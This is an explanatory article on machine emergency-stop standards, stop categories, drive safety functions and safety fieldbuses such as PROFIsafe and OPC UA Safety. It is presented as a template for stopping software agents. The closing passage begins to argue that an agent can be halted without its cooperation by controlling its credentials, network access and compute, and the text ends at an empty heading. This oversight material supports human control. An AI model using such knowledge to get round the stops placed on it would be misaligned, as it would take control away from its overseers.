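# Industrial Emergency Stop Standards as a Template for Stopping Software Agents

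## How an emergency stop works on a machine

An emergency stop, or E-stop, is a function that a person starts with a single action, usually pressing a red button, to avert or reduce a hazard from a machine. It overrides every other function of the machine and stays in force until a person resets it. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, specifies what the stop must achieve. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2021), known as IEC 60204-1, specifies how electrical equipment carries it out. Together they offer a worked-out template for stopping software agents, which are systems in which an AI model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out with tools and credentials.

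In a small production cell, a robot might lift metal blanks off a conveyor and lay them in a hydraulic press, with each machine from a different maker. The arm is swinging at full reach, the press ram is descending and the conveyor is bringing up the next blank when a technician sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the belt and hits the nearest red emergency stop button. All three machines have to stop, but in different ways. The belt can simply lose power, the arm has to brake without throwing its blank, and the ram must not sink under its own weight once the pump stops. The stop signal has to cross between the three makers' controllers, often over a safety fieldbus (a protocol that carries safety signals over an ordinary industrial network). When the technician later pulls the button out again, that must not set anything moving.

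### What the function has to do

Clause 4.1.1 of ISO 13850 sets out the core requirements for an emergency stop, which apply whether the machine runs on electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure. One is that a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. A control that requires confirmation, or that works only after someone has selected the right menu, does not meet this requirement.

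The function must also be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. This includes the setting-up and manual modes in which technicians often run a machine with some of its normal functions switched off. ISO's one limit on the override is that the stop may not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. An emergency stop that also cut the power to the mechanism for freeing the colleague's arm would break this rule.

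Once someone presses the button, the stop remains in force until a manual reset, and no start command may take effect on the stopped operations until then. The robot's controller can keep sending motion commands, but the equipment must not act on them. The reset requires an intentional human action, which on an ordinary button means twisting or pulling it out of its latch. The reset must not start the machine, which requires a separate action. ISO also requires the operating instructions to include an inspection of the machine before the reset. This matters in the cell because the person who releases the button may be standing on the far side of the press from someone whose arm is still inside it.

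A latched button does not protect a fitter who climbs into the press to replace a seal. ISO states in a note that the emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, since anyone passing could release the button. The fitter needs isolation, normally a supply switch they can padlock in the off position. IEC (2016), the sixth edition of the electrical standard, therefore covers isolation and emergency stop in separate clauses and refers designers to a different companion standard for each.

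Clause 4.1.1.5 of ISO 13850 requires hazardous movements to stop in "an appropriate manner", without creating additional hazards and without further intervention. The designer can meet this requirement by choosing a suitable deceleration rate or type of stop, or by fixing a shutdown sequence. Some equipment may have to keep running, and ISO gives magnetic chucks and braking devices as examples. A magnetic chuck holds a steel workpiece on a grinding machine and may release it at speed if the current fails. On some machines the emergency stop also triggers a movement, such as a reversal that frees a hand caught between two rollers. The standard permits such additions but does not specify how to design them. The clause in effect requires a safe state, in which a stopped system causes no further harm even if nobody acts.

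In clause 4.1.1.6, the last in the group, ISO requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A technician who had to consider whether stopping would make the robot drop its load or ruin the press would hesitate, and in an emergency that hesitation can cause injury. The designer, who has time, must therefore consider these effects in advance. The clause depends on all the others in the group, because a technician can safely press the button without thinking only if someone has already established, for every operating mode, that the stop adds no hazard of its own.

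ISO does not claim that every machine can meet this condition. The scope of ISO 13850 excludes hand-held and hand-operated machines, as well as machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO 13850 is also a generic standard, covering one type of safeguard across many machines. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine, such as presses, differs from it, the particular standard takes precedence.

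### The three stop categories

The electrical standard classifies stops by what happens to the power that moves the machine. The definitions below follow *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, a reference page from Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls. "Actuators" are the parts that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders.

| Stop category | Course of the stop | Power to the actuators at standstill | Machine example | Permitted as an emergency stop |
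|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power ("uncontrolled" stop) | Off | A light conveyor that friction halts | Yes |
| 1 | Braking under power, then removal of power ("controlled" stop) | Off | A computer-controlled milling machine | Yes |
| 2 | Braking under power, which then stays on | On | A machine waiting in manual mode for a jog command | No |

An "uncontrolled" stop is one in which the control system plays no part in slowing the machine. This is the simplest and most dependable way to stop a light belt with plenty of friction, but it can be slower on a heavy machine. A motor that drives a large flywheel or roll can also brake it, so cutting the power at once removes the brake as well as the drive, and the mass coasts to a halt.

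Control Design, a trade magazine for machine builders, gives several cases in which category 1 is safer for this reason. A milling machine slows under control to avoid damaging the tool and the workpiece. In a cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension, the sheet could break if the power suddenly went off while it was still under tension. A category 1 stop lets the drives reduce the tension along a set ramp before the power goes off. The magazine recommends category 0 for a fire, however, because people have to get out at once.

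Control Design also describes emergency stops in general as category 1. This rule of thumb is narrower than the ISO standard, which allows either category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the particular machine. The magazine takes its categories from NFPA 79, the US National Fire Protection Association's standard for industrial machinery. NFPA 79 defines the same three categories, so a machine builder who sells in both the US and Europe can use the same terms in both markets.

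Category 2 has many uses. Hydraulic oil may need to keep circulating while a machine stands still, and a technician jogging an axis (moving it forward a little at a time) wants the drive ready for the next press of the button. But Control Design says an emergency stop is never category 2, and the ISO categories for emergency stops are 0 and 1 only. Schneider Electric lists all three categories beneath a reference to ISO 13850, but its list covers a machine's stop functions in general, not just emergency stops.

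Category 2 is excluded from emergency stops because it leaves power available to the motors, and only the control system keeps them still. If a fault in that control system was the reason someone hit the button, the same fault can set the machine moving again with the colleague's hand still in it. With the power removed, the motors can't drive the machine, whatever the controller commands. However, the machine may lose its position or hydraulic pressure, and production takes longer to resume, so designers keep category 2 for ordinary stops.

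### How a drive carries out the stop

In older machines, a large switch physically disconnected the motor from the power supply. Today an electronic drive usually sits between the two and controls the current that turns the motor, and many drives have their own stop functions.

The most basic drive safety function is safe torque off. The drive blocks the pulses that make the motor produce torque, while its electronics stay powered and can still report position and faults. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the German drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE, equates safe torque off with stop category 0. The motor gets no usable energy, which is what "removal of power" has come to mean in practice.

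In safe stop 1, which corresponds to stop category 1, the drive brakes the motor and then switches to safe torque off. SS1-t, the version that SEW-EURODRIVE lists, switches after a fixed time, whether or not the motor is slowing down. If the braking fails, the motor may run on until the time expires and only then begin to coast. The designer therefore has to choose a delay long enough for a normal stop and short enough to be tolerable after a failed one. Other versions monitor the deceleration and cut the torque as soon as the motor departs from the expected curve.

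Safe stop 2 belongs to stop category 2. The drive brakes the motor and then holds it in place under power, while a monitoring circuit cuts the torque if the shaft leaves its permitted position. This is much more reliable than an ordinary category 2 stop, and designers use it where an operator repeatedly reaches into a machine to load parts. It cannot serve as an emergency stop because it leaves the motor energised at standstill.

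Safe torque off has two limits that a designer has to cover by other means. A motor without torque cannot hold up a load, so a vertical axis or the ram of an electric press needs a mechanical brake that closes when power is lost. The motor terminals can also still carry a dangerous voltage, so safe torque off does not protect against electric shock. The IEC provides a separate function for that hazard, emergency switching off, which has its own devices and reference standard.

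The technician can press one button in the production cell without knowing how it stops each machine. The button might trigger safe torque off on the conveyor and safe stop 1 on the robot, and close the valves that hold the ram on the press.

### How far one button reaches

A factory hall may contain dozens of emergency stop buttons, each with a span of control, the predetermined section of machinery that it stops. ISO's default rule is that every emergency stop device covers the whole machine. Designers may make exceptions where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily. If the conveyor in the cell also drew hot parts out of a furnace, stopping the belt could leave the parts to overheat, so the designer might end the button's span before the furnace.

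A span of control can cover part of a machine, one machine or a group. IEC likewise defines the scope of its electrical standard to include a group of machines working together in a coordinated manner, and a cell built from three makers' products fits that description. To set the boundaries of a span, the designer has to consider the factors ISO lists: the layout, judged by the area a person can see from the device; whether someone standing there could recognise danger by sight, sound or smell; the safety implications of the production process; the foreseeable exposure of people to hazards; and any hazards next to the section in question. Much of this list concerns what a person at the button can perceive, so a button ought to stop the things whose misbehaviour its user would notice.

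More than one emergency stop may control the same machine. A button on a robot's stand might stop only the robot, while a button at the gate of the cell stops everything in the cell, including the robot. If people press both, resetting one does not allow the robot to restart, because the other stays in force until it is reset too.

Where a site has more than one span, ISO requires the designer to make each span identifiable where people operate the button. A pictogram or the button's position can do this. The standard advises against solutions that rely on reading text or already knowing the installation, and it links this advice to clause 4.1.1.6. If a button's span were unclear, the technician would have to think about its effects before pressing it.

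### A backup to guards, and its automatic cousin

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. This is because it depends on a person noticing the danger, reaching the button and pressing it, and a machine press can close on a hand well before then. The person in danger may be unable to reach the button at all. Designers therefore try first to remove hazards, then fence off those that remain with guards, gates that cut the power when they open, and light curtains (rows of light beams that detect a hand or a body). The emergency stop is for what these measures miss. According to *Safety of machinery*, the draft next edition of the electrical standard posted by the British standards body BSI, the standard leaves out many requirements on guarding and interlocking that other standards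 impose.

When a light curtain triggers a stop, the robot brakes and stands still, much as it does in an emergency stop. Engineers call this a protective stop, and its trigger and role differ from those of an emergency stop. Under ISO's definition, a human action has to initiate an emergency stop, so a stop that a sensor triggers does not qualify, however urgent the danger. Control Design describes several such automatic stops: an assembly line slows down and cuts the power when a sensor finds an obstruction, a driverless warehouse vehicle brakes for an obstacle in its path, and a packaging line halts when it detects a jam.

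A protective stop may occur hundreds of times in a shift, each time an operator steps in to load a part. It can be a category 2 stop, so that work resumes quickly, and on some machines it clears by itself once the operator has left the zone, provided the risk assessment supports that. An emergency stop is rare, and a person must always reset it. The two often share hardware, since the light curtain and the red button can both trigger the same drive's safe torque off function. But the light curtain works even when nobody has noticed a danger, so the machine doesn't depend on someone always watching, as it would with only the button.

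### How dependable the stop has to be

Any of these functions can fail, for example because a contact welds shut, a wire breaks or a controller freezes. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. Engineers grade safety functions by how reliably they must work when needed. One such scale is the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each level has a numerical reliability target.

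The level applies to the whole function. ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. In the cell, these would be the button, the safety controller and the circuits that stop each machine. If an excellent button is wired to an ordinary relay, the emergency stop as a whole is still mediocre. To reach a higher level, designers duplicate contacts and circuits so that one failure does not disable the stop, add self-tests that reveal a failure before anyone needs the function, and follow a stricter development process to keep out design errors. The level a machine needs depends on a risk assessment, which considers how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

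The levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For machinery, designers can use IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1, which uses a different scale for the same purpose. The European edition of IEC 62061, IEC's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2026), has just been amended. A high rating on either scale doesn't show that the designers chose the right behaviour. If a stop function is designed to let the ram of the press sink, a high integrity level only means that it will do so reliably, so the analysis behind clause 4.1.1.5 has to come first.

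### Editions in force and under revision

The current edition of ISO 13850 is the third, published in September 2015 to replace the 2006 edition. ISO confirmed it without change in December 2020. On 15 October 2025, ISO began another periodic review, which can end in confirmation, revision or withdrawal. In August 2026, the British catalogue still listed the standard as current and under review.

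The revision of IEC 60204-1 is further along. The current version, edition 6.1, combines the 2016 text with an amendment from September 2021. It is also the version to use for modern drives, because the sixth edition added requirements for them and reorganised the clause on control functions to cover safe torque off. The project entry for the seventh edition of IEC's *Safety of machinery* shows that the committee's draft was approved for the next drafting stage on 13 February 2026, with a further step due on 30 November. In May 2025, the catalogue page for the fifth edition, IEC (2005), gave 28 April 2028 as the seventh edition's forecast publication date.

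CENELEC (2025), the European committee for electrotechnical standards, adopted the 2021 amendment only in 2025. It gave national bodies until 30 April 2028 to withdraw conflicting standards, two days after the forecast date of the next international edition. ISO 13850 still formally cites the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, which the IEC withdrew in October 2016. Under ISO 13850's own rule, a dated reference means that edition only, so a designer who followed the citation exactly would use a document that predates the rules on safe torque off.

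The emergency stop button has its own standard, IEC 60947-5-5, and IEC was publishing a second edition in October 2025. The new edition revises the latch test and adds requirements for illuminated buttons whose colour shows whether they are active. These buttons suit portable control panels, which technicians plug in at one machine and then carry to the next. A stop button doesn't work when its panel is unplugged, and a person in a hurry has no other quick way to tell that it is inactive.

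## How one stop signal reaches equipment from many makers

The oldest way to stop several machines with one button is a loop of wire. A low-voltage current flows through a closed contact in each emergency stop button and holds a relay closed at the end of the loop. When someone presses a button, its contact opens, the relay opens and every machine connected to it stops. A broken wire, one of the most common faults, also stops the machines. A short circuit across a contact would keep the current flowing even after someone pressed the button, so designers add a second loop and a relay that compares the two.

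Equipment from any maker can share the loop because the electrical requirements are simple. A button needs a contact that opens when someone presses it, and a machine needs an input that stops it when the voltage disappears. The makers of the conveyor, robot and press in the production cell don't have to agree on any software, and an electrician can check the whole circuit with a meter.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), a brochure from the association behind two widely used industrial networks, says that standards and regulations once ruled out microcontrollers, software and data networks for safety functions. Designers had to use relays, which had the long record of experience that computers lacked. The brochure lists the drawbacks as extra wiring and engineering, machines that stopped in undefined positions, and tedious restarts. A loop also carries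 only one piece of information, so when it opens, it doesn't show which of thirty buttons someone pressed.

IEC 61508 set conditions under which programmable electronics could take over safety functions, and the association released its safety protocol, PROFIsafe, in 1999. Safety messages now travel on the same cable as ordinary ones. The controller can give each machine its own kind of stop and record every press of an emergency stop button. Each button must be tested yearly, so these records save money by leaving only the buttons that weren't pressed that year to test.

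When stop signals moved from wires to networks, equipment from different makers was no longer automatically compatible. Two machines can exchange a stop over a network only if they use the same protocol with matching settings, and the signal passes through switches and software that nobody designed for safety. An ordinary red button from any maker still works, because an electrician wires it to a nearby input module, which turns the state of the contact into a message. Compatibility becomes a problem only from that module onward.

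### The black channel

A factory network may contain switches, cables, radio links and communication chips from a dozen suppliers. Assessing each one for safety, and again after every replacement, would be impractical. Safety fieldbuses avoid this by following the black channel principle, in which designers assume the network is unreliable and make the two endpoints detect every relevant transmission error.

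*Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2024), the current general standard for safety fieldbuses, defines a black channel as a communication system with at least one element that lacks evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508. In a white channel, every relevant element has that evidence. Almost any existing network is a black channel, so makers could add safety messages to networks that were already installed. Software agents also run over uncertified networks, so this part of the industrial design depends less on factory hardware than most other parts do.

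The endpoints can detect that valid messages are no longer arriving, and stop the machine for that reason alone. This matters because no protocol can deliver a stop message through a dead network switch. A network failure then interrupts production but leaves people safe.

IEC 61784-3 names eight ways a message can go wrong, and the table shows how six of them might occur in the cell. The remedies for the first five follow a table that the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, publishes for a protocol derived from PROFIsafe. The remedy for misaddressing comes from the PROFIsafe brochure.

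| Error | Example in the cell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference flips a bit, and "stop" arrives as "run" | Check value calculated from the data |
| Repetition | A switch sends an old "run" message a second time | Message number; time limit with receipt |
| Wrong order | An older "run" arrives after a newer "stop" | Message number |
| Loss | The "stop" message never arrives | Message number; time limit with receipt |
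| Delay | "Stop" arrives after the hand has reached the press | Time limit with receipt |
| Misaddressing | A message for the conveyor reaches the robot | Identifier unique to each connection |

The other two are insertion, in which a message from elsewhere enters the stream, and masquerade, in which an ordinary message happens to look like a valid safety message. All these errors are accidental, and the checks do not protect against deliberately forged messages. IEC 61784-3 leaves security to a separate series of standards.

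A timer in the receiver is not enough to enforce the time limit. In a lecture on Siemens industrial controllers, Walter (2025) describes a case where such a timer fails. Messages are sent every 10 milliseconds, but each takes slightly longer to cross the network than the one before. The first takes 10 milliseconds, the second 11, and the third 12. They reach the receiver 11 milliseconds apart, so a timer set to 15 milliseconds never runs out. If the delay kept growing at this rate, the hundredth message would be 109 milliseconds old on arrival, and the receiver would still accept it as fresh.

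PROFIsafe exposes the drift with acknowledgements rather than time stamps, which would require safely synchronised clocks at both ends. The sender issues a new message only after the receiver has acknowledged the last one, so a message that arrives before the timer expires cannot be older than the timer's setting. Both ends must therefore exchange messages constantly. If the system sent a message only when someone pressed the stop button, a cut cable would look the same as an unpressed button.

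Even a "black" network must meet some requirements. PROFIsafe depends on the controller polling its devices in a regular cycle and on each device responding to only one controller. The association also requires fewer than 100 switches in a row and a router between parts of a site that reuse the same safety addresses. Wireless links are acceptable if they are secure and reliable enough not to trip the machines constantly.

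### Inside a PROFIsafe message

PROFIsafe connects a safety controller, called the F-Host, with F-Devices such as input modules, light curtains and drives. The "F" stands for fail-safe. In the cell, one F-Device might read the red button and another might be the robot's drive. The F-Host exchanges messages with both and runs the program that links the button to the drive.

A PROFIsafe message travels inside an ordinary network message, much as a sealed envelope travels in a mailbag. It has three fields:

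- **Safety data.** This field holds the state of the button or the command to the drive. The association recommends no more than 12 or 13 bytes for factory machines, because every F-Host has to support that length. The maximum is 123 bytes.
- **Control byte or status byte.** The F-Host sends a control byte and the F-Device answers with a status byte. They keep the two ends in step and carry flags, such as one that reports a device fault.
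- **CRC signature.** This is a 32-bit check value. CRC stands for cyclic redundancy check.

The sender calculates the check value by treating the message as a polynomial with coefficients of 0 and 1, dividing it by a fixed polynomial and keeping the remainder. The receiver repeats the division on the message it receives and rejects the message if the remainders differ. A CRC catches every single-bit error and every burst of errors no longer than the check value. Simpler checks are much weaker. A parity bit, for instance, misses any error that flips two bits.

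If a message has turned into pure noise, the chance that a 32-bit check value matches anyway is 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. Walter points out that research from 1988 showed the risk is greater at lower error rates with some polynomials, although engineers had long taken pure noise for the worst case. Protocol designers therefore have to test their polynomial across all error rates and at every message length they use. The association puts the rate of dangerous failures for PROFIsafe at less than one in 10⁹ hours, whichever network carries the messages. That is under 1% of what SIL 3 allows for a whole safety function, and leaves the rest for sensors, controllers and motors.

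These calculations usually assume that each bit fails independently, but a real fault may corrupt several neighbouring bits at once. The 2024 amendment to IEC 61784-3 adds a model for such faults.

### The number that never crosses the network

The check value alone would not show that a message is old. If a network switch stores a valid "run" message and delivers it a second later, the check value still matches the data. PROFIsafe therefore numbers its messages, but it does not send the numbers over the network.

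PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes the older version, in which both ends keep a 24-bit counter called the consecutive number and use the control and status bytes to keep their counters synchronized. The sender includes its counter in the CRC calculation but transmits only the data, the control or status byte, and the CRC result. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own counter and compares the results. If a network switch replays an old message, the results don't match because the sender used the old count and the receiver used the new one. Both ends also include the device's safety address in the calculation, so a message for the conveyor fails the check at the robot.

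The association chose a number much longer than one bit to distinguish each message from the next, because switches have buffers that can hold several old messages. On a simple cable, a single alternating bit would have been enough. Leaving the number out of the transmission also keeps messages short and means the receiver doesn't need to make a separate comparison.

The method could fail when a router delivered a message to the wrong device and interference also flipped some of its bits. The check always catches a wrong address on its own, but the difference between two fixed addresses is always the same pattern, and certain bit errors can cancel that pattern in the CRC calculation. Walter simulated every combination for two receivers with the addresses 0x0001 and 0x1156 (in hexadecimal) and a 16-bit check value, and found that the probability of accepting a wrong message could exceed the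 supposed ceiling of 2⁻¹⁶, about 1.5 in 100,000. This is a serious objection for a black channel, since the protection would depend on how the network fails.

The current version replaces the counter with a 32-bit Monitoring Number, which both ends generate with the same pseudo-random generator. Each connection seeds its generator with a value derived from its address. If a message is delivered to the wrong connection, the resulting mismatch looks random, so no pattern of bit errors is more likely than another to cancel it. Both ends still include the number in the CRC calculation without sending it over the network.

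### When a valid message is late

Every F-Device has a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a valid message with the next Monitoring Number arrives. If none arrives within the watchdog time, the device goes to its safe state. For example, if the cable to the robot breaks, the robot's drive stops the arm without a command from the F-Host. The F-Host also monitors the messages that each device sends back.

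When messages from the input module are late or fail their check, the F-Host replaces the module's data with fail-safe values, normally all zeros. Designers assign 1 to a healthy, unpressed button and 0 to a pressed one, so the program treats a failed module like a pressed button. Outputs follow the same rule, and a zero at the drive removes the torque. The F-Host also starts up with fail-safe values, so a machine cannot move before its safety connections are working.

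Some devices, such as the association's example of a fan on a burner, are not safe when switched off. PROFIsafe has one flag that the F-Host can use to command such a device into its own safe state, and another that the device uses to confirm it has reached that state. The protocol delivers the command reliably, but the device's maker and the machine's designer have to decide in advance what the safe state is.

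A brief signal can start and end between two messages. The association therefore requires a device to hold its stop demand for at least two successive Monitoring Numbers. A latched emergency stop button does this easily, but a sensor that detects a hand for a few milliseconds may have to lengthen its signal.

Communication may recover a moment after a failure, but the machine normally stays stopped until a person acknowledges the fault. A light on the device can show that acknowledgment is needed. PLCnext Engineer's *Diagnostics*, a help page for another maker's safety controllers, tells operators to remove the cause first and to keep everyone out of the danger zone while acknowledging the fault. This precaution resembles the inspection before an emergency stop is reset, although here a timer, not a person, started the stop.

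### How long the stop takes

A designer needs to know the safety function response time (SFRT), the longest time that can pass between a change at the input and the reaction at the output. Most of it comes from ordinary delays, and the rest allows for a failure as the signal passes through.

The signal crosses five stages: the input device, the network, the F-Host, the network again and the output device. If D is a stage's worst-case delay and W its watchdog time, then

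SFRT = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅) + the largest value of (W − D)

The sum covers a system in which every stage is as slow as it can be while still working. The second term covers a failure in one stage, which the system discovers only when that stage's watchdog runs out. The formula includes only the largest excess, because the method assumes no more than one failure at a time. The association's brochure and ABB's *Safety function response time*, a page from the manual for a safety controller, agree on this formula. ABB works it through for a digital input, a PROFINET network and a digital output:

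| Stage | Worst-case delay (ms) | Watchdog time (ms) | Excess (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input module | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Network to the controller | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Safety controller | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Network to the output | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Output module | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The delays add up to 58.5 milliseconds, and adding the largest excess brings the total to 73.5 milliseconds. ABB simplifies the calculation by using the full watchdog time as the delay for the modules and the controller, which leaves them with no excess, and half the watchdog time as the delay for the network. Half is plausible for one direction because the watchdog has to cover both a message and its acknowledgement. ABB notes that a more detailed analysis could give a shorter time.

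This delay affects how far a light curtain must stand from the press it guards. Designers assume that a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, so it can travel 14.7 centimetres in 73.5 milliseconds, and the curtain must be at least that far from the danger. The ram also needs time to stop after the output has switched. If that took 100 milliseconds, the hand could travel another 20 centimetres.

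Other parts of the system can add more delay than the network. ABB's equivalent system without PROFINET takes 58.5 milliseconds, only 15 less than the PROFINET example. Replacing the digital input with an analogue one raises that example's time to 135.5 milliseconds, because ABB allows 67.5 milliseconds for the delay inside the analogue module.

The watchdog setting matters more than either. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Entering safety parameters* recommends at least three times the cycle time of the safety program, and gives 150 milliseconds or more as typical for its drives. If ABB's example used 150 milliseconds instead of 30, with everything else unchanged, it would take 253.5 milliseconds, and the light curtain would have to stand half a metre away. The two companies' equipment differs, so this calculation does not compare their products.

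If the watchdog time is too short, brief delays on a busy network will stop the machine unnecessarily. The association warns that such nuisance trips may tempt staff to tamper with the safety function or remove it. ABB advises engineers to measure the slowest response in a test run and set the watchdog about 30% above it. That margin protects against ordinary variation, but the test run may not include the network's longest delays.

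### What lets different makers' products work together

The F-Host and the F-Device can come from different companies because PROFIsafe is a published international standard, IEC 61784-3-3, that any maker can build to. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2010), an edition of the standard that the IEC has since withdrawn, covers the message format, the states each end can be in and the reaction to each type of malfunction, including memory failures inside switches. The holders of patents on the IEC's safety profiles have committed to license those patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

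A published protocol does not describe each individual device, so every device comes with a General Station Description (GSD), a file in a standard format that lists the device's parameters and the layout of its data. An engineer loads the file into the configuration software for the F-Host. The file includes check values to detect errors introduced on a hard disk, which could otherwise change the meaning of a safety message.

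At start-up, the F-Host sends each device the same kinds of parameters, regardless of maker, including the safety address, the watchdog time and the safety integrity level the user expects. The device compares the address with its own, often set by a small switch on the housing, and the level with a value the maker stored in it. A device meant for the conveyor but plugged in at the robot would fail the address check.

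The settings specific to one type of device are harder to standardise. A laser scanner may have tens of kilobytes of them, mostly the shapes of the zones it monitors, and engineers still set them with the maker's own software. PROFIsafe standardises only how these settings are stored. When a technician replaces a broken scanner, the new one receives a signature of the correct settings, detects that its own don't match and downloads the stored copy, so the technician doesn't need the maker's software.

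Makers can also interpret the same document differently, so the association tests products. PROFIsafe describes each end as a finite state machine, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. Its designers could therefore use a program to generate every possible case, including those a product must reject, and turn the cases into an automated test. F-Hosts must also meet conformance classes, so that every F-Host supports every F-Device. In 2016, four laboratories worldwide were accredited to run the tests, and the association counted more than 5 million PROFIsafe devices in use.

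Passing the test shows only that a product implements the protocol correctly. The product could still be unsafe, because PROFIsafe detects errors on the network, not faults inside the device. An independent body such as TÜV, a German testing organisation, assesses the whole device under IEC 61508. The IEC says that adding any of its family of safety fieldbus protocols to a standard device does not make it a safety device.

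The IEC doesn't certify products, and a maker could in principle build an untested PROFIsafe product. To prevent this, the association obliges the companies and institutions involved to follow its PROFIsafe Policy. It allows F-Hosts and F-Devices to operate on its networks only if they are certified under IEC 61508. Ordinary devices on the same network also need proof of conformity, so that an uncertified sensor can't disturb the traffic of certified drives.

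### Rival safety protocols

PROFIsafe solves the problem only for the makers who use it. IEC 61784-3 is a family of standards with general rules and a separate part for each protocol. CIP Safety belongs to the CIP family of networks, Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE) to EtherCAT, and openSAFETY to POWERLINK. All three are black channel protocols with similar remedies, but they are incompatible with PROFIsafe and with one another.

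The EtherCAT part, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2010), shows why. An FSoE message begins with a command field and can contain several check values, and each connection passes through five FSoE states: reset, session, connection, parameter and data. An FSoE drive that received a PROFIsafe message would find no valid command or matching check value and would reject it. If no valid message followed, the drive's watchdog would stop the motor. The incompatibility is therefore safe, but a cell can't operate this way.

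A builder whose robot uses PROFIsafe and whose press uses FSoE can buy a certified gateway that translates between them, use a controller that supports both, or wire a safe output of one controller to a safe input of the other. Like the old loop, the wired connection works with any maker's equipment but carries only one piece of information. The IEC's common rules have made the protocols comparable but not interchangeable, and any vendor-neutral scheme that sets only principles risks the same problem.

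### OPC UA Safety between controllers

PROFIsafe was designed for communication between a controller and its own devices. A production line also needs to send safety messages between machines' controllers, and this is where equipment from different makers most often has to communicate. Many makers already use OPC UA, an open standard for industrial communication, to exchange ordinary data. Writing for PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, Weber acknowledged in *Technical work on OPC UA Safety completed* that OPC UA had no common way to carry safety signals.

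PROFIBUS & PROFINET International and the OPC Foundation set up a joint working group in 2018 to let controllers from different makers exchange safety signals. *OPC UA Safety* explains that the resulting protocol, also called OPC UA Safety, takes most of its methods from PROFIsafe. It uses a black channel, a Monitoring Number and a time limit with acknowledgement of receipt, and it doesn't need synchronised clocks. In a cell with a robot and a press, the robot could keep PROFIsafe for its own drives and the press could keep FSoE, while their controllers exchanged the stop signal through OPC UA Safety.

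Controllers that are linked directly can interpret the same data differently. One might use the third bit of a message for "guard closed" while its neighbour reads that bit as "guard open", and every transmission check would still pass. According to the trade site instrumentation.co.za, OPC UA Safety also tests whether both partners interpret the data in the same way. It prescribes common error texts too, so a technician tracing a fault across several makers' controllers sees the same message for the same fault.

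The specification supports applications up to SIL 4, one level above the limit for PROFIsafe. As with PROFIsafe, the controller that runs it must also meet the required level, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *OPC UA Safety Specification*. IEC made the specification an international standard, IEC 62541-15, when it published *OPC unified architecture* on 27 February 2025. The standard covers communication between controllers, although its scope mentions that other uses would be easy to add.

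Certification is only beginning. The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Safety Test Tool for OPC UA Client/Server certified* (2025) announced in December 2025 that TÜV SÜD had certified a tool for testing products. The tool covers client/server communication, in which one controller requests data from another. It does not yet cover PubSub, in which a controller publishes data to many receivers, or OPC UA FX, a newer extension for exchanges between controllers and with field devices. The foundation's president called OPC UA Safety ready for broad adoption, but in the same month the foundation's *Compliance Corner* (2025) listed choosing a laboratory for safety certification as a task for 2026. Makers therefore had a certified test tool but no laboratory yet to certify their products.

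A single protocol from controller to motor will take longer. The OPC Foundation's *Field Level Communications Corner* (2025) describes a joint demonstration planned for a Nuremberg trade fair in November 2026, with prototypes of drives, input modules and other devices that use OPC UA FX. Millions of installed devices use the older fieldbuses, and factories keep machines for decades. For some years, OPC UA Safety is therefore more likely to connect groups of equipment that use PROFIsafe, CIP Safety or FSoE than to replace those protocols.

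### PackML, a shared vocabulary without a safety rating

Makers of packaging machines have agreed on names for the different ways of stopping, which is simpler than a safety protocol. PackML, short for Packaging Machine Language, is a model of the states a machine can be in and the commands that move it between them. The trade group OMAC developed it, and the International Society of Automation published it as a technical report. With PackML, a filler and a labeller from different makers can report "held" or "aborted" to the same line computer, and each term means the same thing for both machines.

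PackML has three relevant grades of interruption. *Hold* pauses a machine for a cause within it, such as an empty label roll, and production resumes where it left off. A separate command, *suspend*, covers causes outside the machine, such as a jam further down the line. *Stop* brings the machine to an orderly standstill, and an operator has to reset it before it can run again. *Abort* is for serious faults and halts the machine as fast as it safely can. After an abort, an operator clears the fault, which puts the machine in the "stopped" state, and then resets it.

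These PackML names resemble the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, but they describe what the machine is doing and how it may resume, not the power at its motors. PackML also has no safety integrity level. An abort command normally passes through the ordinary controller and network without a watchdog like PROFIsafe's, and a frozen controller may not respond to it.

Builders use the safety circuit and PackML together. When someone presses the emergency stop, the safety circuit stops the motors, and the ordinary controller changes its PackML state to "aborted" so that the rest of the line can respond. The upstream machine might go to "suspended" because its products have nowhere to go. If the PackML message is lost, bottles may pile up on the conveyor, but the safety circuit has already stopped the machine that trapped someone's hand.

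## The case for giving software agents the same kind of stop

In the production cell, a drive can cut a motor's torque regardless of what the robot's controller commands. Supporters of a similar stop for software agents point out that an agent's AI model also relies on other components to act. The model only produces text, which a surrounding program turns into payments, emails or deleted files. For most of these actions, the program needs outside resources such as a password, a network connection or computing time. Whoever controls those resources can stop the agent without its cooperation.

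### A stop in the agent's surroundings

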